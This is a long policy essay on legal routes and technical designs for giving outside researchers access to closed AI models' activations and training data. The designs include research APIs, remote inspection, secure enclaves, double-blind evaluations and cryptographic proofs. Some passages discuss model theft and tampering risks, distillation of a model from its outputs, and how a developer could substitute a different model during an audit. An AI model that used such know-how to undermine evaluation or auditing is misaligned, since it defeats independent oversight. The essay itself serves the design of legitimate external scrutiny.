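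The same applies to experts. The publishers rely on a report by Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist who studied the evidence for them. Much of what the motion takes from the expert analysis, including conclusions about how the missing logs distorted the sample, is blacked out in the public version. So are most descriptions of the tools OpenAI built to search its data. An academic in that position may learn a lot about a closed model but be unable to publish it, and may later have trouble proving that an unrelated paper doesn't draw on what he saw.

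The parties can also end the process at any time by settling. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to a chatbot, killed himself. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could make the evidence public. After a settlement, protective orders usually require each side to return or destroy the other's confidential material.

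### The public right to court records

Someone who is not part of a lawsuit can ask to see what the parties have filed. In *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978), the Supreme Court recognised a general right to inspect and copy judicial records, although it refused broadcasters copies of the White House tapes. This right comes from common law, the rules that judges have developed through their decisions. For some records, the First Amendment provides a stronger right, which grew out of the *Richmond Newspapers* ruling on open trials.

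The federal appeals court for New York set out the test for public access to court documents in *United States v. Amodeo* (1995) and *Lugosch v. Pyramid Co.* (2006). A document counts as a judicial record if it is relevant to the court's work and useful in the judicial process. Merely filing it is not enough, and papers that the parties have only exchanged in discovery do not qualify. The judge then decides how strong the presumption of public access should be. It is strongest for papers that help decide the merits, such as evidence attached to a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to rule without a trial. The judge weighs that presumption against reasons for secrecy, such as privacy and competitive harm. If the First Amendment right of access also applies, sealing must be essential to protect a higher value and no broader than necessary.

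California's federal courts, which hear many suits against AI developers, use a slightly different test for sealing court papers. A company needs "compelling reasons" to seal papers more than tangentially related to the merits, but only "good cause" to seal others, such as those attached to an ordinary discovery dispute.

An outsider can ask to intervene in a lawsuit for the limited purpose of unsealing records, even with no stake in the dispute. The company must then justify keeping each document or passage secret, and the judge can order a redacted version. In *Brown v. Maxwell* (2019), the *Miami Herald* and its reporter Julie Brown used this procedure to unseal about 2,000 pages from a settled defamation case connected with Jeffrey Epstein.

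The most useful precedent for AI researchers is *United States v. Johnson*, which involved a program that New York City's medical examiner had developed to interpret mixed DNA samples. The medical examiner kept the source code secret, but a defence expert examined it under a protective order and criticised how the program worked. After the news organisation ProPublica intervened, Judge Valerie Caproni lifted the order in October 2017, and ProPublica published the code. However, a public laboratory owned the program and had already replaced it, so the commercial argument for secrecy was far weaker than an AI company's would be.

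Judges have also made some records in AI cases public. In January 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected a broad request by Meta to seal papers in *Kadrey*, saying it was "designed to avoid negative publicity". In the papers, employees discussed the use of pirated books. But in *Tremblay* even the size of the GPT-4 dataset stayed under seal. Embarrassing emails are apparently easier to unseal than the technical details a safety researcher needs.

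### The university group goes to court

The group would need its own legal claim to become a party. Its members could perhaps sue for copyright infringement if the company had trained on their articles. They could then seek the data containing those articles, but they would have difficulty connecting the honesty data to the claim, and even more difficulty connecting the activations. If they sued only to obtain research material, the court might dismiss the suit and penalize them for bringing it for an improper purpose.

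The group would get further as an expert witness. If a patient sued a developer after its model gave her false medical advice, her lawyers might need to show that the model's activations distinguished the true answer from the false one it gave. The group's experiment tests almost exactly that. The lawyers could ask for a Rule 34 test on relevant prompts, and for the honesty data to show what the company had tried to prevent. The judge would probably allow far fewer than 10,000 prompts, and only on medical subjects. The company might object to an expert who also worked with its competitors. The group could publish only what became public in court.

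The group could apply at once, under its own name, to unseal court records. In September 2026 the parties in the OpenAI case asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial, so the evidence attached to their motions should carry the strongest presumption of openness. According to Hendrix, Stein admitted 56 briefs from outside organisations on 6 November, but filing such a brief lets an organisation argue about the law without seeing sealed evidence. The group would have to apply for that evidence separately, preferably naming specific documents such as expert reports on the training data. It might obtain some of them with redactions, but it would not obtain activations that nobody had recorded or honesty data that neither side had filed. A settlement would not necessarily defeat the application, because papers already filed remain subject to the right of access.

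## What can companies set against a right of access?

If a legislature gave researchers a right to examine model internals, a company would probably challenge the law before any researcher could use it. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a much weaker law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law takes its property and forces it to speak. Other companies could add that access puts the model at risk of theft, exposes other people's personal data and copyrighted work, or breaks export rules. Some of these objections could block access altogether, while others would only affect its terms.

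### Trade secrets as property

The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register the products. Congress later let the agency use such data to assess competitors' applications and disclose much of it to the public. Whether this amounted to a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

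- Before October 1972, the pesticide law promised no secrecy, and a company in a heavily regulated industry could not reasonably count on it.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law promised to keep trade secrets confidential. Breaking that promise would be a taking unless Monsanto received fair compensation.
- After September 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose the data and submitted it anyway in order to sell its products, so there was no taking.

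Even for the middle period, the Court would not block disclosure, because Monsanto could claim compensation from the government afterwards.

AI companies depend on secrecy more than most companies do. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains that copyright probably does not protect weights, since a mathematical process produces them without a human author, and that patents cover only some improvements to a model. That leaves trade secret law, which gives the owner no protection once the secret becomes public.

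The case most favourable to the companies is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce risks to public health. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement two to one. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publication destroys a trade secret and is therefore always a taking. The other applied the Supreme Court's usual three-part test, which covers the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. According to Musser, no other court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets, so the ruling is weak evidence of how an AI law would fare.

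Legislators could follow *Monsanto* and announce in advance what developers must open to researchers, without promising secrecy. Companies that then trained and sold new models would know the terms. They would have a better claim over models trained before the law passed, because the Supreme Court's reasoning about the earliest pesticide data relied on a long history of regulation, which AI developers did not have when they built their first large models.

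A company could also reply that Monsanto received a registration in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court said that permission to sell ordinary produce is not a special benefit that the government can trade for property. Selling a language model in the United States requires no licence, and legal scholars disagree about whether a legislature could create one and require disclosure as a condition. Musser suggests a more cautious design, in which a company that objects must first go to arbitration over compensation. The pesticide law had such a procedure for data used to help competitors, but the Massachusetts law had no way to compensate anyone.

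xAI has tried these arguments against California's AB 2013, which requires a "high-level summary" of training data covering twelve topics, such as who owns the datasets, roughly how many data points they contain, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), he accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found xAI's account of its own secrets too general. A company defending its honesty data against the university group could be much more specific about its secrets, because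 the group wants the examples themselves.

### Does it matter that the researcher keeps the secret?

All these disputes involved publication or use by competitors. A vetted researcher would receive the material in confidence, and American law seems to treat such disclosure differently. The Supreme Court said in *Monsanto* that owners lose their property right when they disclose a secret to people who have no duty to protect it. If researchers have such a duty, the material remains a trade secret in law.

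The tobacco companies' conduct supports the distinction. Torruella (2002), in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly*, noted that Texas also required brand-by-brand ingredient lists but did not publish those that counted as trade secrets. The companies complied with the Texas law and never challenged it. This suggests that they mainly feared publication, though it doesn't prove the law was valid, and Texas gave the lists to officials rather than to academics.

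A company could argue that the essence of property is the right to keep others out. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The farmers did not have to show any economic loss. If a statute made a developer admit researchers to its offices, the developer would cite this case. But the ruling concerned physical entry, and it made an exception for reasonable inspections that the government requires as a condition of a licence or permit. A law that required the company to send activations to a secure facility elsewhere would avoid most of the problem.

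The more practical worry is that researchers cannot forget what they have seen. An academic who studies a company's honesty data may join a competitor a year later, and nobody could easily prove which of her ideas came from the files. A legislature could require a waiting period before researchers join a competitor, as some governments do for departing officials, but this would discourage some of the best applicants.

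Researchers also need to publish their findings to act as watchdogs. In a footnote in *Monsanto*, the Court explained that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. If disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the loss comes from what customers have learned about the product and is not a taking. The university group could therefore publish a finding that a model outputs statements its activations mark as false, even if the company's sales fell. The footnote would not cover publishing the company's method for honesty training, because competitors could copy it.

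It is also doubtful that the group's activations are a trade secret. Under the definition used in *Monsanto*, a trade secret is information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors. The company has never recorded these activations and would normally discard them. It could fairly object that they reveal things it does keep secret, such as the model's hidden width, but it could address this by transforming the activations before release or by requiring confidentiality.

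### Europe's exceptions for lawful disclosure

The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive protects secret information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights and honesty data would normally qualify. But Article 3 makes it lawful to acquire or disclose a secret where EU or national law requires or allows it, and Article 1 preserves laws that make companies disclose information to the public or to authorities in the public interest. A company therefore cannot use the directive to defeat a right of access in another statute, such as the one in Article 40 of the Digital Services Act.

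Article 5 of the directive also protects people who acquire or reveal a secret while exercising freedom of expression. It would help a journalist sued by the company over leaked training data, but it does not oblige the company to give a journalist anything. Like a safe harbour, it therefore protects people who already have the information.

The company could also argue that the access law itself violates its rights to property and to conduct a business under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. European courts would ask whether the law is proportionate, and confidentiality, vetting and limits on what researchers receive would all help show that it is. The EU Court of Justice refused to accept trade secrecy as a blanket defence in *Dun & Bradstreet*. Such a defence seems unlikely to succeed against vetted researchers either, although they lack the personal stake that the claimant had in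 that case.

### When disclosure becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies enjoy this protection too. American courts mostly use one of these tests for mandatory disclosure:

- Under strict scrutiny, the usual test for compelled speech, the state must show a compelling interest and use the narrowest means of achieving it. Few laws survive.
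- Under *Central Hudson* (1980), which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under *Zauderer* (1985), the state may require sellers to give factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome.

The outcome often depends on which test the court applies. Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) describes a California law, AB 587, that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, misinformation and similar content. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed that decision. It held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they forced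 a company to state its opinions on contested subjects, and that the requirement would probably fail strict scrutiny. California gave up that part of the law in a February 2025 settlement.

xAI hoped to bring AB 2013 under the same reasoning. It argued that California wanted to influence what its models say by targeting the data they learn from. Long extracts from Bernal's order appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He found nothing political about a consumer wanting to know whether a model had learned from medical data, and classed the summary as commercial speech because it helps people choose between products.

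Bernal then applied *Central Hudson*, observing that the Supreme Court has mostly confined *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements. Under *Central Hudson*, xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. He left open whether summaries would help consumers, and noted that curiosity alone is generally not a sufficient state interest.

xAI appealed in March. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports the state's answer, that the law serves an important governmental interest in transparency. The Knight Institute, which litigates for free speech, also took California's side. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that transparency laws can break up the "information monopolies" of large technology companies, a phrase close to the one the Strasbourg court used about the state in 2009.

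xAI put its case to the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law remains in force in the meantime, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law, so even a clear ruling would not finally decide whether it is constitutional. A win for xAI on free speech would still be a bad sign for stronger disclosure laws, because AB 2013 asks for so little. As CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a group that supports the law, points out, it does not require anyone to publish weights or source code.

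### Are activations speech?

A company could start from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated the sale of pharmacy records as protected and said that creating and disseminating information is speech. By that reasoning, a file of activations might also be speech.

But Vermont had tried to stop willing companies from sharing and using those records. A company that gives numbers to a researcher because the law requires it isn't expressing anything. The group writes the prompts, the model computes the activations, and no reader would take 5 million lists of numbers for the company's opinion. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress did not compel protected speech when it required law schools to give military recruiters the same help as other employers, even though that help included sending emails. Courts also routinely order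 companies to produce documents without asking whether producing them is speech.

A company's free-speech claim would be weak even if model outputs were speech, and courts have not settled whether they are. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. A model's activations are further from expression than the words a user reads.

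The honesty data is a harder case because people wrote it, so its examples and ratings reflect their judgement about what counts as a false statement. That judgement is controversial on disputed political subjects. A company might say that the state is making it reveal its editorial views, as California did with AB 587. But AB 587 made companies write reports for the state, whereas the group wants copies of existing records. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit objected to a California law that required companies to write assessments of how their services might harm children. Legislators who want to avoid such objections should ask companies only for data and let researchers assess it.

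Confidentiality weakens a company's takings claim but could strengthen its speech claim. Bernal treated AB 2013 as a regulation of commercial speech partly because it informs customers. A researcher in a secure room is not a customer, and the public would learn only what she later published. If a court decided that handing over honesty data was speech, the state could therefore find it harder to rely on the more lenient tests. The state would do better to present access as an inspection of a product, which is also a more natural description.

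### Theft and tampering

Security is the objection with the most support among people who also want outside testing. RUSI, a defence and security think tank in London, convened researchers, evaluators and AI companies to assess the risks of each kind of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on 39 experts and had funding from Google. It rates a risk as high if the harm would be much harder to cause without that kind of access, medium if access helps noticeably, and low if access contributes only indirectly. The table shows some of its ratings.

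| Kind of access | Copying the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Low | Not rated | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | High |
| Internal test results | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |

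Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall. Someone who can alter weights or safety controls can make the model behave badly for every later user, whereas a clever prompt affects only one session. They rate queries and test results among the least risky, but warn that no access is risk-free. Even an ordinary user can ask a model many questions and train a cheaper imitation on the answers, as OpenAI suspects the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing.

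Meta's experience with LLaMA supports caution about sharing weights. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers. Someone soon put its weights on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not take them back. The approval process did not protect the model once outsiders had copies.

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the report acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of the real incidents it cites did not involve outside evaluators. For the university group, the bigger limitation is that the table puts activations and weights in the same row. The rating for copying is high because someone could steal the weights, but a file of activations does not let anyone run the model.

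Activations carry more information than text, so a company could object that releasing them makes its model easier to imitate. But the group's 10,000 prompts come to about 5 million tokens, while GPT-3 was trained on roughly 300 billion, or 60,000 times as many. Nobody could build a useful copy of a frontier model from so small a sample. The risk would be greater if the law let any group ask for unlimited activations, and regulators would have to watch for several applicants pooling what they received.

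The honesty data carries a different risk because it could reveal how the company builds its models. Hurel and colleagues rate this risk as high for training data, and passwords and locked rooms cannot stop a researcher with access from learning a method. But they conclude that developers should match protections to the particular access instead of restricting everything. A company that objected to the group's request on security grounds would need to say which of these risks the request creates and why ordinary precautions would not contain it.

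### Personal data in the training set

Training data contains the names, opinions and sometimes medical histories of people who never agreed to having them used. A company can reasonably say that letting researchers read the data would intrude on those people again. Conversations with users are especially sensitive, and so are records that identify the workers who rated the model's answers.

European law allows for research of this kind. Under the GDPR, a company may process personal data when EU or national law obliges it to, so a statute that clearly required companies to give researchers access would supply the legal basis that a voluntary arrangement might lack. The GDPR also generally treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, provided there are safeguards. Sensitive data, such as details of health or political beliefs, need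 a more specific provision in law. An American statute would not count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so a developer ordered by Congress to give researchers access to European users' conversations would need another legal basis.

Privacy is mainly a reason to remove identifying details and give researchers a sample, as OpenAI had to do with its ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case. Researchers could reduce the problem further by asking only for examples that contractors or models wrote, with nothing taken from users.

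Activations raise fewer privacy concerns when researchers supply the prompts, because they can leave out personal information. The model might still have memorised facts about real people, and its activations could reflect them, but the answers it gives to ordinary users carry the same risk more directly.

### Other people's copyright

Publishers and authors own much of the text used in the first phase of training. If a company copied that text onto a researcher's computer, the owners might sue both the company and the researcher. Some companies also hold material under licences that forbid sharing it.

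The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them, and a contract cannot take that right away. The directive does not say whether a regulator's order makes access lawful when the company obtained a book from a pirate site, so legislatures should settle the point in the access law. In the United States, the copyright statute lists research among the purposes that can count as fair use. AI companies that defend training on millions of books as fair use would also have some difficulty arguing that it is not fair use for a few researchers to examine the same books.

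The researchers may not need copies. Plaintiffs' lawyers examined OpenAI's data on the company's machines and took away only notes and statistics. Copyright matters even less for the honesty data, because the company probably owns most of what its contractors wrote.

### Export controls

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export, even if that person works in California. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have applied such controls to the weights of the most powerful closed models, but that May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Until 2026, export controls looked like a minor problem for researchers.

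On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models "by any foreign national", including the company's own employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier, and that officials disagreed with the company about a possible way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it suspended access for all customers. President Trump later said the company was no longer a threat to national security, and Anthropic released a newer version of Fable to the public in November.

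Such an order would block the university group's request, at least for its foreign members, whatever their rights under other laws. A European regulator could demand the activations, but the company would then have to choose between a fine in Europe and a possible criminal penalty at home. The usual exemption for academic work might not help, because it covers technology that results from fundamental research meant for publication, but not controlled technology that a company supplies for the research.

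Companies cannot create an export-control defence themselves, because it depends on a government decision that may last only days or weeks. Such a decision can also block access that has nothing to do with internals, as the June order did when it stopped foreigners from asking the models even ordinary questions. When no such order is in force, a company that cites export controls should have to identify the rule and say whether it has applied for a licence. An access law could require this, and could start the researchers' deadline only after the government decides.

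RUSI objects that officials decided on security grounds who may use these models, without publishing criteria or providing a way to appeal. A researcher's right of access created by Congress could at least force the US government to give reasons for an exception, which a right created by the EU could not do.

### Which defences could defeat the request?

Companies' defences are strongest against a request for a copy of the weights. One leak could destroy the company's trade secret and let anyone remove the safeguards, as the LLaMA leak showed. An American court might well rule that the demand was a taking of property, and a European one could find it disproportionate. If researchers instead asked the company to run their analysis on weights that stayed on its servers, these objections would mostly affect who qualified, what code they could run and whether they could alter the model.

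Only an export order seems able to defeat a properly drafted right of access to activations. The free speech claim is weak, privacy and copyright barely apply to prompts the researchers wrote, and a limited number of activations would not let a competitor copy the model. Trade secrecy could justify withholding details of the architecture or supplying activations from two layers instead of a hundred.

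A law requiring companies to publish all their training data would probably fail in the United States as a taking, and would also face objections under privacy and copyright law in Europe. Confidential inspection of a sample is much easier to defend. The university group's request is most open to challenge where it seeks the automated graders and graded tasks in the honesty data, because these show competitors how to train a model and redacting names would do little to protect them. A court might uphold the rest of the request but let the company withhold the graders and tasks, or let it show the group how the graders scored the group's own examples without revealing how they work.

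## How can outsiders study a model without holding a copy?

If a company keeps its weights on its own machines, researchers have to run their experiments there. Some evaluators do this in person at the company, by invitation. Engineers have also built several ways to do it remotely. These remote methods differ in what the researcher gets back, whether the company can see the test, and what evidence there is that the company used the right model.

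### A research interface with tiers

Companies designed their commercial interfaces for customers rather than scientists. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, proposed that companies build a separate "research API" for safety work. This would be a form of structured access, which lets outsiders do defined work on a model without receiving a copy. To find out what the API should offer, Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. In nearly half of the papers, researchers studied models that their own organisation had built. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, relied on an API alone.

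Researchers can study a model through an interface to the company's server. They can send prompts and get back answers and word probabilities, or send extra training examples and have the server fine-tune a version of the model for them to prompt. The company also gives information about the model's size and training, offers related models for comparison, and keeps old versions running so that others can repeat the work. Researchers can't see the weights, but they can test what the model can do and bring out some of its hidden abilities.

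Bucknall and Trager wanted companies to reserve the more sensitive functions for researchers they trust more, perhaps under confidentiality agreements, and to give each project only the access it needs. A board separate from the company's own research, or an outside organisation, could decide who gets what. A regulator could also do this, much as the coordinators do under the Digital Services Act. Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that researchers who receive model information in confidence may be unable to publish results that depend on it, a drawback that matters a good deal to a public watchdog.

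The core features Bucknall and Trager recommended do not include access to activations, which the university group needs. But their wider list of possible access includes letting researchers run their own calculations on a model's internals. They point out that a researcher can train a probe this way without seeing the activations.

Their interviewees disagreed about how much this would conceal. One thought that researchers could map where a model processes a fact without learning the actual numbers. Another replied that any such arrangement would reveal a lot about the architecture, such as the number and size of the model's parts. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, note more generally that access to one part of a model may reveal another, and that little data exists on the risks of each kind of access.

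### Sending the experiment to the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which the US National Science Foundation supports, already lets researchers study open models without holding a copy. It keeps large models loaded on shared computers, and researchers experiment on the models' internals over the internet. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works.

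The researcher writes ordinary code that names a model, a prompt, a layer and a calculation. The program NNsight turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to the server as a text file. The server runs the model on the prompt and performs the researcher's operations in between the model's own. It then returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. In one example, a few lines of code raise three of the internal numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model writes "lie" where it would have written "truth".

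NDIF lets researchers read and change a model's activations, compute gradients and train small additions to the model, but they cannot access the stored weights directly. For models of 3 billion parameters or more, a standard experiment ran faster on NDIF than on a computing cluster where the researchers had to load the model themselves. NDIF was also much faster than Petals, an earlier system that sends activations to the researcher's computer and back, because NDIF does the calculation on the server and sends only the result.

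NDIF offers free access to several models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models, but not to closed ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the system, and mention that Anthropic had already built a remote inspection tool, Garçon, for its own staff. Garçon lets users run any code they like, so offering it to strangers would be reckless. NNsight's fixed set of operations is easier to control, but a company would still have to limit how much a researcher could save, to prevent someone from copying the model piece by piece.

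In this arrangement, the company sees the whole experiment, including the prompts, the correct answers and the method. The researcher also has to take the company's word that it ran the experiment on the model it sells.

### When the researcher's test is secret too

A test loses much of its value once a developer has seen the questions, because they may end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Evaluators therefore want to test a model without showing the developer their questions, but the developer doesn't want to give them the weights.

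A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that runs agreed code on data the machine's operator cannot read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key that exists only inside the hardware. It also signs a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software the enclave is running, which anyone can compare with the hash of the software they expected. Defeating both protections would normally require the cloud provider and the chip maker to work together.

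An enclave protects one customer from a cloud provider, but an evaluation involves two customers who don't trust each other. The developer's code reveals how its model works, and the evaluator's code reveals how it will grade the answers. Each wants to keep its own code private but doesn't want to approve the other's code without reading it, since that code might copy its secrets out of the enclave.

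Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only basic functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. The work then goes as follows:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator prepares its questions and grading code. They can exchange dummy versions to make sure the two fit together.
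2. One of them rents the enclave. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
3. Each checks the signed fingerprint of the enclave's software.
4. Both upload their material in encrypted form and review each other's redacted code.
5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they agreed on.

### What the pilots did

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, a tiny one in 2024. Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, tested OpenAI's old public model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. These stood in for secret material. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on a call, but moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The evaluator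 could also see the model's full architecture, which no company would accept for a frontier model.

In summer 2026 Google used the double-blind design on a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest in its family, running on a single NVIDIA H100 processor. AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, tested the model with questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and decrypted and graded the answers itself. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. The technical report gives no running time, and its slowdown figure of less than 5% comes from NVIDIA's measurements rather than from the pilot.

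Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The evaluator, AVERI, still had to trust Google in several ways. AVERI accepted that some of Google's code would remain proprietary, so it could neither inspect all of the code nor check it against the agreed list. Google's own services signed and verified the record of what ran. Google also supplied the cloud, so AVERI could not rely on the usual assumption that the cloud provider is independent and has little reason to cheat. An enclave at another cloud company, with a verification service that Google did not run, would be more convincing.

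The public learned little about the model. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score. AVERI took no payment for the work. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, as PySyft's main long-term supporter and Google as one of its early supporters. The software lets the parties decide who receives the result, so a law using this design for independent research would have to require that the researcher receive the result and be allowed to publish it.

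Both of these trials looked only at a model's outputs. In a third experiment, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain used an enclave service from the company Tinfoil to capture activations from GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight NVIDIA H200 processors. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for Tinfoil, reports that the enclave slowed the model by about 7% in ordinary use, but by 33% with a tool for recording activations attached.

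The difference arises because a processor normally replays a stored sequence of operations for each token, and the recording tool can't work with this replay. The machine has to issue the operations one by one, so the enclave must encrypt much more traffic between the main processor and the graphics processor. The tool is slow even without an enclave. In one set of timings, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave, nearly five times the normal time. This delay is tolerable for a study of 10,000 prompts, and McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could reduce it.

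Nobody has publicly reported capturing activations from a closed frontier model this way. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a design in which a standard interface gives evaluators analytical results but not raw weights, and output controls limit what they can take away. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

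Large models would also be harder than the Gemini pilot because they run on many processors at once, and some developers use chips other than NVIDIA's. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 reported in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, after an October 2025 workshop, that Google's own AI chips did not yet support enclaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a general gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those already in place.

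### Proofs about the model and its training data

An enclave's guarantee requires trusting the chip maker. Cryptographers would replace that trust with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to specific weights without disclosing them. The developer can then prove that a model with exactly those weights produced a given answer.

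Such proofs are still slow to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, although the finished proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, one machine would need about 104 days to produce proofs for all the university group's prompts, and longer for a frontier model, which is much larger.

The group could instead ask for proofs on a random sample. Suppose the company used a different model for a tenth of the prompts. If it had to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the group would check, 50 proofs would expose the substitution with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The 50 proofs would take at most 12.5 hours for the 13-billion-parameter model.

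Proving how a company trained a model is harder still. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built a system called Kaizen, which proves that a particular dataset produced a particular model without revealing either. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters, Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove each training step of 16 examples. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but the developer would have to run the computation to produce it, and a frontier model has many thousands of times as many parameters.

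A much less demanding method would help with the honesty data. When training a model, the company could arrange fingerprints of all its examples in a tree and publish the fingerprint at the top. It could later prove that an example belonged to the original set by revealing a short chain of fingerprints. For a million examples, the chain has 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. This would stop the company from writing more flattering examples after the group's request arrived, but it wouldn't prove that the company used a given example in training or included everything in the tree.

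An auditor also needs to know that the tested model is the one customers use. A fingerprint of the weights confirms this only if the company's commercial service can produce the same fingerprint. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype in which a model passes its tests inside an enclave and users can afterwards verify that they are using a compliant model. A developer would have to serve its customers from enclaves for this to work widely. Anthropic published design principles for such a service in 2025, including for chips that lack their own enclaves.

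### Open weights as a substitute

A company might tell the group to study an open-weight model instead. Anyone can download one, read every activation, retrain it and keep the test secret. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. The best open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so they are good enough for much safety research.

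The company could add that researchers have not made full use of the models they already have. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored under 40% on a broad multiple-choice test, although much better open models existed. Part of the reason is the cost of hardware, since a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of processor memory, spread over several machines, just to load. Public services like NDIF would help with this cost more than a legal right would.

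But researchers can't learn what a closed model is doing by studying an open one. Methods don't always transfer between models either, as the attempt to rebuild Anthropic's auditing game on Llama showed. Some abilities appear first in the strongest models. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that the open models of 2023 struggled so much with a simple reasoning task that it was hardly worth studying how they did it. A lag of a few months also matters more when researchers want to know whether a new model has a dangerous ability that older ones lacked.

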